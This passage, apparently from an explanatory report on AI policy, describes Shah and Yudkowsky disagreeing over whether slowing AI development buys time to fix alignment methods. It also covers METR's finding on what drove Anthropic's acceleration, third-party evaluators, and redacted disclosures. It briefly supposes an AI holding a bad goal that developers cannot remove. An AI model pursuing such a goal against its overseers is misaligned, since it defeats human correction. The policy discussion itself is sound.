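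Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful those extra months are. If partial methods raise the capability level at which failure is fatal, developers could use the time to make the methods work. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to remove a bad goal once warning signs appear, people would need the time to come up with a new idea, and it is harder to predict how long that would take.

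Slowing training compute alone might also achieve less than it seems to, since METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came from something else. Developers would have to limit their use of AI in their own research too, and outsiders would have to be able to see whether they did. Anthropic has committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. He also defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster.
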